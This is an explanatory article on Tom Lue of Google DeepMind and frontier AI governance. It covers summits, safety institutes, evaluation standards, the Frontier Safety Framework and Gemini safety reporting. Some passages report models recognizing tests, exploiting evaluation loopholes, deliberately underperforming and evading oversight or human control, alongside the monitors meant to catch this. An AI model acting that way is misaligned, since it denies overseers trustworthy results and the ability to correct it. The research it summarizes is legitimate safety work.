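# Tom Lue of Google DeepMind on the governance of frontier AI

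## Tom Lue's role and his first public statements, 2023

Tom Lue is a lawyer who oversees legal affairs, public policy, and frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models. He was its general counsel and head of governance before becoming Vice President of Frontier AI Global Affairs. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly about how governments should regulate advanced AI, how countries should cooperate on it, and what his own company should commit to.

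Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. In October 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) used "frontier" for a coming generation of models that it hoped would far exceed those then in use. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers and governments use evaluations to judge risk before or after a model's release. For example, an evaluation might check whether a chatbot gives biased answers or whether a model can help someone break into a computer network.

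An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in late 2023 and have since renamed both. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, describes its testing of Google DeepMind's frontier models in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, along with a research agreement to share data and publish jointly.

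### From government lawyer to DeepMind

Lue studied at Harvard University and Harvard Law School. He clerked for federal judges Gerard Lynch and Reena Raggi in New York and for Justice Sonia Sotomayor at the US Supreme Court. The American Law Institute's *Thomas S. Lue*, a member profile from his time as general counsel, also lists work at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz before he entered government.

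At the Justice Department he worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, and focused on national security and emerging technology. He then became deputy general counsel, and for a time acting general counsel, of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that prepares the president's budget and reviews agencies' regulations. He had also been a congressional staffer, and he says he has worked in all three branches of the US government.

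He moved to Google as senior counsel to its emerging technology teams, then became deputy general counsel at Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, where he handled regulatory, product, litigation and employment matters. He then joined DeepMind. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated profile, gives his title as VP of Frontier AI Global Affairs and lists legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams under him. He held that title by September 2, 2025, the date of *Leadership in the Law*, an interview with him by the law firm Mayer Brown. Given these responsibilities, his statements about regulation are close to company policy, which is a good reason to check them against what the company does.

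In August 2026 Google changed the leadership above Lue. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, told staff that Hassabis would give up DeepMind's daily management to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, the background included pushback from DeepMind employees, the loss of several top researchers and a Gemini model that was months late. Neither man mentioned Lue in the messages, and Lue's title after that month remains unconfirmed.

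Within weeks, another change came closer to his own field. Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). That organization handles Google's lobbying and public policy. The fullest account here is second-hand. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared for the independence of their research and their access to the people building Gemini. Some asked unsuccessfully to transfer to teams staying in DeepMind. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen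 their influence on the safety of its models.

Two years earlier, Google had argued for the opposite arrangement in *Building for our AI future*, which announced in April 2024 that responsible-AI teams were moving into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." That reasoning supports the staff's concerns. It is unclear whether any of the 90 had reported to Lue. His title also includes "Global Affairs," but he worked at DeepMind, not in Google's corporate division.

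### The two interviews

On October 24, 2023, about a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Lue was the guest on *Google DeepMind talks AI risks*, a 23-minute episode of the podcast POLITICO Tech. According to the show notes, the topic was how regulators should assess the risks of AI and who should be responsible for dealing with them, and Lue would tell the host, Steven Overly, how Google DeepMind was answering such questions. The notes don't include his answers.

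Lue answered a set list of questions from Derek Robertson (2023) in *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Tom Lue*, published in a POLITICO newsletter on December 8. The newsletter edited and condensed his replies. Google had launched Gemini that week.

Asked for an underrated idea, Lue talked about the speed of science. The Human Genome Project took more than a decade and cost about $3 billion, and he said AI could let researchers skip much of that kind of labor. His main example was AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He credited it with mapping over 200 million of them, "the entire known protein universe." In October, the company had described the same release slightly more carefully, as predicted structures for nearly all cataloged proteins.

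Robertson also asked him to name an overhyped technology. Lue rejected the word and said instead that "polarizing discourse around AI and existential risk can sometimes generate headlines" and overshadow the more immediate risks of systems already in use. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Lue objected to the polarized way people argued about that possibility, and he qualified even that objection with "can sometimes." He added that developers and rule-makers must consider "the entire spectrum of risks," near and long term. He did not call existential risk remote or say that people who worry about it are mistaken, so this answer does not establish that he is a skeptic about it.

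### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Lue gave no example of the overshadowing he had in mind, so the claim has to stand on other evidence.

The argument in its favor starts from the limited time that ministers and safety teams have. Google DeepMind acknowledged this limit in its submission to the Bletchley summit on October 27, 2023, three days after the podcast, writing that the range of possible evaluations is huge and that someone has to allocate time and attention among them. If testers spend a week checking whether a model could help with a biological weapon, they have less time to test for bias. The summit also directed attention to frontier AI. Britain's technology secretary had asked the company about its practices in that area, and the company welcomed the chance to focus the international conversation there. That conversation offers little to a job applicant whom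 a faulty screening program has rejected.

Rules against future dangers cost a company little this year, while rules on bias or privacy affect products it already sells. Critics have long suspected that the industry prefers to discuss the future for this reason. Lue's remark doesn't fit that suspicion well, since he was a developer's general counsel asking for more attention to the present. But talk of extinction invites proposals for licenses and pauses, which developers have their own reasons to dislike, so we can't determine his motives from the remark.

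One argument against the claim is that attention may not be fixed. Alarm about extreme risks can bring money and staff into public bodies that go on to study ordinary harms as well. In the same newsletter as the interview, Robertson reported that European negotiators had just failed to agree on the EU's AI Act after a 22-hour session, and were stuck on the use of AI by police and security agencies, including a proposed ban on facial recognition. This suggests that a year of headlines about extinction had not pushed a present harm out of the negotiations. However, the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, before most of those headlines, so the example doesn't show which newer issues, if any, were never taken up.

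The better evidence against crowding out lies in how the work is organized. In its submission Google DeepMind described a single route for risks of both kinds:

- A dedicated team works with a model's developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which records the model's risks and benefits and the planned protections, and which they update as development goes on.
- The model also goes through a set of evaluations that depends on its type.
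- The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders, draws on both and recommends whether the project should proceed, and on what conditions.

At that date, the company's testing was further along for present harms than for future ones. Its tests for the language models it had already deployed covered content safety, fairness and inclusion, and its evaluations were most thorough for well-studied harms such as bias and dangers to children. It was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities in biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which roughly means a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. Some of these are also present harms. A chatbot that manipulates its users is already a problem, and would be a worse one if it became much more capable. The team that Google moved in 2026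 also covered both present and future harms, with work that included weapons testing and chatbot psychology.

All this evidence comes from a company's description of itself to a government, and the company gave no budgets or headcounts that would show whether one kind of work was displacing the other. From the available evidence, Lue's claim is believable about newspapers and summits but has little support as a description of his own laboratory in 2023.

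### Lue's words beside the Bletchley submission

The company in its submission and Lue in his December answers both asked for attention to existing and new harms, but with different emphasis. Lue warned a newspaper's readers that focusing on one kind of risk could draw attention away from the other. The company was writing to a minister who had asked about frontier AI, and much of its submission concerned systems that did not yet exist. Google DeepMind thought it plausible that future models could carry out cyberattacks, deceive people in conversation, help develop biological or chemical weapons, or operate other dangerous AI systems. Malicious users might exploit such abilities. A model might also cause unintended harm through a failure of alignment, which means making its behavior match what people want.

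The company was considering a scheme that would sort models into risk categories, each with its own recommended protections. Before training, staff would assign a new model a category by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models, leaving a margin for error. During training, they would check whether the model was performing much better than projected. Afterward, they would apply the protections for its category. Developers who wanted looser protections would have to go to an expert committee, which would look at evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks on the model). Google DeepMind said that it was only exploring the scheme and that current models were unlikely to need it. Its later Frontier Safety Framework, a set of published rules for spotting dangerous capabilities and responding to them, took up the same basic idea.

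The company sounded more cautious about testing in October than Lue, its general counsel, did six weeks later. It acknowledged that the field had no established best practices for safety evaluations, that choosing a threshold for "safe enough" was a value judgment, and that nobody should treat evaluations as a failsafe. Lue then told Robertson that Gemini had "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date," which compares Gemini only with Google's earlier models.

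### Expertise in government

Asked what government should be doing about technology that it was not, Lue answered, "We need more AI expertise and talent in government." He drew on his own decade in government to explain how hard officials find it to keep up with industry. He said that PhD-level experience among senior British officials working on AI safety had grown significantly that year, though he gave no figure. He expected the new British and American safety institutes to build up knowledge within government, and he welcomed the promise of faster AI hiring in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

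Few people in the industry would argue with any of this, but the expertise is hard to obtain. Lue wanted governments to recruit it. Google DeepMind's submission had also proposed that leading laboratories help policymakers develop expertise and build up the capacity of outside evaluators. The company was already giving outside researchers structured access to one of its leading models. Officials need that access to test models, but a regulator that learns the subject from the companies it oversees may also pick up their sense of which risks matter and which tests are reasonable. Hiring is the better safeguard of the two, but it is more difficult because governments compete with the laboratories for the same people; Lue himself had moved from government to industry.

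### The four efforts he praised

The year's surprise, for Lue, was "the momentum around global coordination on AI." He named four efforts:

- **The White House commitments.** In July 2023 Google and six other AI companies made voluntary promises to the US government on safety, security and trust, including testing their models before release.
- **The G7 Code of Conduct.** The G7 countries issued this voluntary guidance for developers of advanced AI on October 30.
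- **The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI.** The secretary-general set up this panel of experts in late October to recommend ways of governing the technology internationally.
- **The Bletchley summit.** On November 1 and 2, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

Three of the four arrived within about a week, just after his podcast appearance, so his surprise at the pace is believable. The word "global" fits less well, because the White House commitments were an agreement between one government and a group of mostly American companies. Google DeepMind hoped that the summit would win them wider international support. It also wanted countries to agree on common principles so that their rules could work together, and it wanted frontier developers to follow a shared process for managing risk. It had recently founded the Frontier Model Forum, an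 industry body to develop common safety practices, with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

None of the four efforts could punish a company for ignoring it, and Lue did not claim they could. He told Robertson that they were "laying the foundation for established norms." He left out the EU's AI Act, the one major project of that season that would bind companies by law. He may not have considered it a milestone yet, since negotiators were still arguing over it on the day the interview ran.

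## Lue's 2024 proposals for international coordination and what became of them

On May 20, 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI summit, Google DeepMind published *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), the fullest policy text to carry Lue's name. He wrote as "we" throughout, so the post gives the company's position, and we can't separate his own opinions from it. Lue started from the view that many frontier risks are global and made four proposals: lasting status for a new scientific report on AI risk, summits that stay focused on frontier safety, a common approach to evaluations, and an effort to avoid a "patchwork" of national testing regimes.

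### A climate panel for AI

Lue argued for the scientific report on the grounds that nobody knows much about the risks of future models and that policymakers wanted an independent view. An interim version had come out a few days before the summit. He hoped the report would become a central input to later summits and, if it succeeded, gain "a more permanent status, loosely modeled on" the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

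Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Its volunteer scientists review published studies on climate change, rather than doing new research, and write an assessment every five to seven years. Government delegates then approve the wording of its summary line by line. The scientists describe what different policies would probably do, but don't tell governments which to choose. Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the language, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later in negotiations.

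The AI report has grown without acquiring that kind of standing. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. For the second, in February 2026, its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped subjects the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright, and concentrated on risks from frontier AI. Google DeepMind was among the industry reviewers. The writers had full discretion over the text, and no government approved the wording. This lets them work quickly (they issued two interim updates between the editions), but it gives governments less of a stake in the findings.

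The United States is not among the nominating countries, although its Commerce Department had put its name to the 2025 edition. According to Bengio, American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back it. A more permanent body might not have kept the United States involved, since President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC itself in January 2026.

The report's future also depends heavily on Britain. The UK AI Security Institute runs its secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the British Crown owns the copyright. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio said he was committed to continuing to support such reporting, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). One scientist's promise does not give the report permanent status.

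The United Nations has meanwhile created a body that is legally closer to the IPCC. In August 2025, the General Assembly approved terms of reference for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The United Nations chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, with Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs (United Nations, 2026). The members serve in a personal capacity. They released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and the United Nations expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

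This panel has the international mandate that Bengio's other report lacks, but it covers more than the narrow subject Lue wanted. Its seven fields include education, the economy, human rights and child safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the panel's remit at three years, so it is not permanent either. The co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. In Delhi, Bengio suggested a middle course for his own report, which would add policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them, roughly as IPCC authors do.

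One difficulty with copying the IPCC is that AI changes too quickly. The UN panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that rate it grows three- to eightfold in a year, so even an annual report is badly out of date on this measure before the next one appears. An IPCC-style cycle of five years or more would be useless for tracking it. "Loosely modeled" was therefore a sensible qualification, and the yearly editions have served policymakers better than a faithful copy of the IPCC would have.

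### Summits that stay on safety

Lue wanted the summits to become a regular forum for building consensus, with "a unique focus on frontier safety" so that they would not duplicate the work of other bodies already discussing AI.

The Seoul summit came close to what he wanted. Sixteen companies, including Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. But the South Korean and British hosts had also put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda, so the focus was already widening beyond safety the day after his post.

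The agenda widened much further at France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, whose themes included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing communiqué, which critics had already faulted for its lack of enforceable commitments, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The British complaint is fairly close to Lue's position. In Paris, Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI had to be international but that there seemed to be less cooperation, and "that doesn't bode well," though he had no specific plan for reviving it.

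The Delhi meeting, held from February 16 to 20, 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits around the world. Safety was still discussed, including in an hour-long session on Bengio's report, where he spoke with Singapore's digital minister and the director of the British institute, among others. In *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Google instead promoted new infrastructure, wider connectivity and partnerships. Hassabis called the summit "an incredibly important convening point for international dialogue," as quoted in *From Humble AI Beginnings to Scientific Discovery* (2026). Lue has no known public remarks from Delhi.

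None of this proves that the company had given up on Lue's idea, since a business would be foolish to talk only about catastrophe at a summit on access in India. But there is little sign that the company pushed for the idea.

Lue's post didn't address one cause of the drift. Host governments set the agenda, and most countries have no frontier developer. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Tanner and colleagues noted that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the UN's consultations that year; most other groups put safety first. Lue wanted a forum that was both global and narrowly focused, but the more countries join, the harder it is to keep them on a subject that only a few of them can do much about. A smaller meeting of countries with developers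 or testing institutes could stay on frontier safety, though it would have a weaker claim to represent other countries.

The duplication Lue feared happened anyway. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders had lunch with executives from Google DeepMind and other AI companies, the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these meetings was mainly about frontier safety, and the Geneva dialogue is mandated to meet only once more.

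### A common approach to evaluations

Lue described evaluations as essential to governance decisions and said the science behind them was still at an early stage. The American and British safety institutes had agreed that April to work toward a common approach to testing. Lue wanted other countries to build on that agreement, and suggested that the Seoul summit start with a roadmap for developing and standardizing tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body Google co-founded, was already discussing best practices with both institutes.

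Standardization matters because a model's score depends on how the test is run. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task one time in ten. An institute that allows a single attempt will record a success rate of 10%. An institute that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record about 65%. Officials comparing the two figures might think they came from different models.

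This proposal made progress for a while. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. That November, nine countries and the European Union launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In the network's first joint exercise, members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could affect the results.

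Both institutes then changed. On February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The same day, the government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed," and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government had narrowed the institute's subject but kept the frontier testing that Lue cared about.

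The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its technical work still resembles Britain's. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Lue had imagined countries writing a common approach together, but under these instructions the United States would write it and other countries would accept it.

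The international network survived, but in December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

Government testing before release has nonetheless become more common in the United States. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made such agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind's came almost two years after Lue had praised the institutes' cooperation. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* by NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that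 testers can evaluate capabilities the safeguards would normally block.

A month later, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives NIST an advisory role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this would connect to CAISI's work or run separately. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a month later, the White House still had not released the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other countries can hardly align their tests with the framework until they see it.

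Britain's institute also tests models, including Google DeepMind's, before and after release. The low point for Lue's proposal came when the Trump administration asked American developers not to give that institute their new models before release. The administration dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story that relied on the Telegraph. The story named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the developers affected. It is unclear whether the request also covered Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner. The reversal means that American companies can again cooperate with Britain without offending their own government, which is still well short of the joint testing that the two institutes were doing in 2024.

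### The cost of a patchwork, and its benefits

Lue warned, without giving an example, that national testing regimes could duplicate or contradict one another, and that such fragmentation "could inadvertently harm safety or innovation."

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on June 30. American and British testers both want to test whether it could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. The Americans use their own questions, inside a classified facility, on a version without safeguards. The British use different questions and want the model connected to different software tools. The developer's few biosecurity specialists therefore have to prepare two versions, support two groups of testers and answer two sets of follow-up questions. On June 15 the British find a serious problem and the developer retrains the model. The American results then apply to a model that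 nobody will release, and both groups have to start again. If ten more countries set up their own testing regimes, the specialists might do little else. Fragmentation could therefore harm safety as well as profits, because the same specialists would otherwise be fixing the problems.

However, the second test can catch dangers that the first misses. Suppose that any one test misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If two tests fail independently, both will miss it only one time in 25, but if every country accepts the result of a single test, the chance of a miss stays at one in five. The true gain is smaller because real testers read the same research and use similar methods, so their mistakes overlap. Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each test independently flags one safe model in ten, and either country can hold up a release, about 19% of safe models will face a needless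 delay. These delays seem worth accepting for biological weapons, where a miss could be catastrophic, but they would be harder to justify for milder risks.

The case for independent tests has also become stronger since 2024. Bengio and colleagues found that models were distinguishing tests from real use, and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. A single well-known, shared test would be easier to game, both for a model that behaves differently when tested and for a developer that wants a good score.

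Another danger is that countries might agree only on the weakest standard, since any agreement needs the consent of its least willing member. The American order on prerelease access expressly rejects mandatory licensing. In Geneva, the European Union's representative warned of a race to the bottom, while the American official stressed adoption and economic growth. A standard that every country would sign today would probably be voluntary and modest.

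Much therefore depends on whether a common standard would let countries add their own tests. If it did, Britain could add some whenever it thought the shared tests too weak. Lue did not say whether his standard would allow this. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer one that doesn't, since otherwise any country could bring back the extra work.

It would probably be better for countries to leave the tests themselves varied and standardize how developers provide secure access, how testers report results and what counts as an incident. This would remove much of the duplication in the example above. Some work in this direction has already begun. The British institute gives away Inspect, a software framework that other evaluators can use to run tests. Its director, Adam Beaumont, said in Delhi that he wanted a wide range of outside evaluators, comparable to accounting auditors. California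 and New York have worked together on a definition of an AI incident, although each state keeps its own law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying its frontier AI law to affect governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Lue also asked for shared frameworks for managing risk, and offered Google DeepMind's new Frontier Safety Framework as a contribution. Twelve companies published or updated similar documents in 2025, but there was still no unified approach, as the law firm Covington noted on its blog Inside Privacy. In December 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors will add to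 the number of people checking each model, but governments will have trouble comparing the results if each company's auditor reports differently.

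## Regulation and company safety commitments in his 2025 and 2026 interviews

Lue's 2024 proposals dealt mostly with what governments should do together. In interviews over the next two years, he also discussed what developers should do themselves, though few of his exact words are available in writing. The clearest quotation is from February 4, 2025, when Google DeepMind published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), he argued that a company leading on capabilities also had to be "at the forefront on the responsibility safety side."

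He gave a technical reason for revising the framework. Developers had learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, and were starting to build agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks on their own. Lue said this meant that "the suite of responsibility and safety evaluations and mitigations" had to evolve. This also matters for legislation because lawmakers often define frontier models by how much computation was used to train them. Semafor gave the example of R1, a powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would not have covered R1 because so much of the model's ability came from computation after training. The article concluded that almost any law passed then would soon be out of date. Lue did not make that claim, and his remark is compatible with a law that regulators can update.

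Three of Lue's later appearances are less well documented. Mayer Brown's summary of its September 2025 conversation mentions his sense of mission, helping a company to be "both bold and responsible," and AI's potential to give more people access to legal information. On January 24, 2026, he was a guest on Ayesha Khanna's podcast Amplify, in an episode on liability, jobs, access to models and data sovereignty (a country's control over its own data). We know of no transcript, so we can't say what positions he took on those topics. The episode's title, "We Might Not Be Ready For AGI," is Khanna's and is not evidence of Lue's view of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities in all areas).

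Five days later he appeared with Dawn Bloxwich, who works on responsible development at Google DeepMind, in *How DeepMind Red‑Teams AI* (2026), an episode of CNBC's podcast The Tech Download. According to the show notes, Bloxwich explained the company's testing, while Lue compared regulation in the EU, the United States and Asia and argued for harmonized standards that protect people "without stifling innovation." Under such standards, countries' testing and reporting rules would be similar enough that one set of safety work satisfies them all. The wording is CNBC's, but the position follows from Lue's 2024 warning about a patchwork of national tests.

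### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

The current version, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company undertakes to watch for severe risks in four areas:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale
- AI that speeds up AI research, or that escapes human control

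For each area, staff start with a route to severe harm and work backward to the minimum set of abilities a model would need. That set is a critical capability level. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale," compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not quantify "severe." A model reaches the most demanding level, which concerns research, when it can, at roughly the same cost, replace any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities.

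Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and another covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out them seriously undermining human control. There is no tracked level for cyberattacks.

The company looks for these abilities with early-warning evaluations, which it runs before a new model's first outside release. It repeats the full assessment for later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, since an attacker would do the same. Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, which makes a model less likely to cross the critical level between tests. When a model reaches the alert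 threshold, staff estimate how far it is from the critical level and prepare a response. If they decide it is still far away, they may raise the alert threshold instead.

There are two kinds of protection. Security measures stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities, make a released model harder to misuse. If a model reaches a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

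"The appropriate governance function" then decides whether to release the model. Google DeepMind doesn't identify this body in the framework, whose governance section is a single paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating a disagreement. The company's 2023 submission to the British government was more specific and named the Responsibility and Safety Council. Lue's teams cover legal affairs and frontier safety, so they probably take part, but an outsider can't tell who makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, judged the new version an improvement overall but called the governance section thin and criticized the reliance on internal judgment.

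### A cyber example: Gemini 4 Argon

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Google therefore had reason to prepare protections before a stronger model arrived.

Gemini 4 Argon followed in the fall. Google said the model could find and patch critical software flaws, an ability that also helps attackers, who need to find flaws before they can exploit them. On October 1, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google gave the model first to trusted cyber defenders, without its cyber guardrails, and said developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. The framework allows this kind of release whether or not a model has reached the critical level. For a small, private release, reviewers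 can skip the full capability assessment if they accept the remaining risk, although a model at the critical level still needs a safety case.

A public release is harder to justify. If testing puts a model like Argon at the critical level, Google needs safeguards that block help with attacks but still allow ordinary programming. Even if these stop 99% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Testers therefore have to check both which requests the safeguards cover and how well they withstand a persistent attacker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on each question, and another on cyber testing by independent external testers. Staff would add the results to the safety case, and reviewers would approve the release, refuse it or ask for stronger protections.

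The reviewers may also consider what competitors have released. If a rival's model can already find the same flaws and has weak safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk, because attackers could use the rival's model instead. This reasoning is sound for one company on one occasion, but the rival can reason the same way about Google, and the least careful developer could end up setting the standard for everyone.

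Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, described the policy more firmly in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), saying that if a model were reaching a critical level without appropriate mitigations, "then we would not be launching." What counts as appropriate can vary, since the framework lets reviewers accept weaker protections when other companies' models are just as dangerous.

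The Argon report also supports Lue's view that tests have to keep changing. Google DeepMind included a section in the weapons chapter on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, which would make a dangerous model look safe. One possible check is to read the model's reasoning. In 2025 King told Semafor that reasoning models, which write out their steps, might be easier to understand, like a student who has to explain an answer in an exam. Monitoring that reasoning is now one of the safeguards in the framework.

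### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised other governments and the public much of this at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to assess its models' risks before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each also agreed to assign responsibility internally, explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Companies had to disclose how they were carrying out these promises, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

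Google kept the promise to publish. It released its first framework four days before the Seoul summit and its second the week before the Paris summit, when Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step toward common standards. Google's record on the thresholds is weaker, because a limit that moves with competitors' behavior is hard to describe as a point beyond which risk is intolerable.

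The argument over openness began when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming." Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, but the criticism continued. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who found the card "meager" and "worrisome."

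That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its AI safety commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, organized the letter and made the case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some by the UK AI Security Institute.

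Google's best defense is that the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting. Google had also labeled the March model experimental, but that is a weak defense because members of the public could use the model, and the exception in Google's current framework covers small, private releases rather than experimental ones. Google DeepMind also used the label inconsistently. It first called the March version a "Preview" in the model card, then changed this to "Experimental" in a later edition. On the available evidence, Google probably tested the model in time. But it was not open about the results while people were deciding whether to rely on the model, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing them. Whether this broke the commitments depends on how long a delay one thinks they allow.

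Google has since reported in much more detail. It published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. On October 13, about two weeks after the first defenders received Argon, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

### Binding rules in Europe and California

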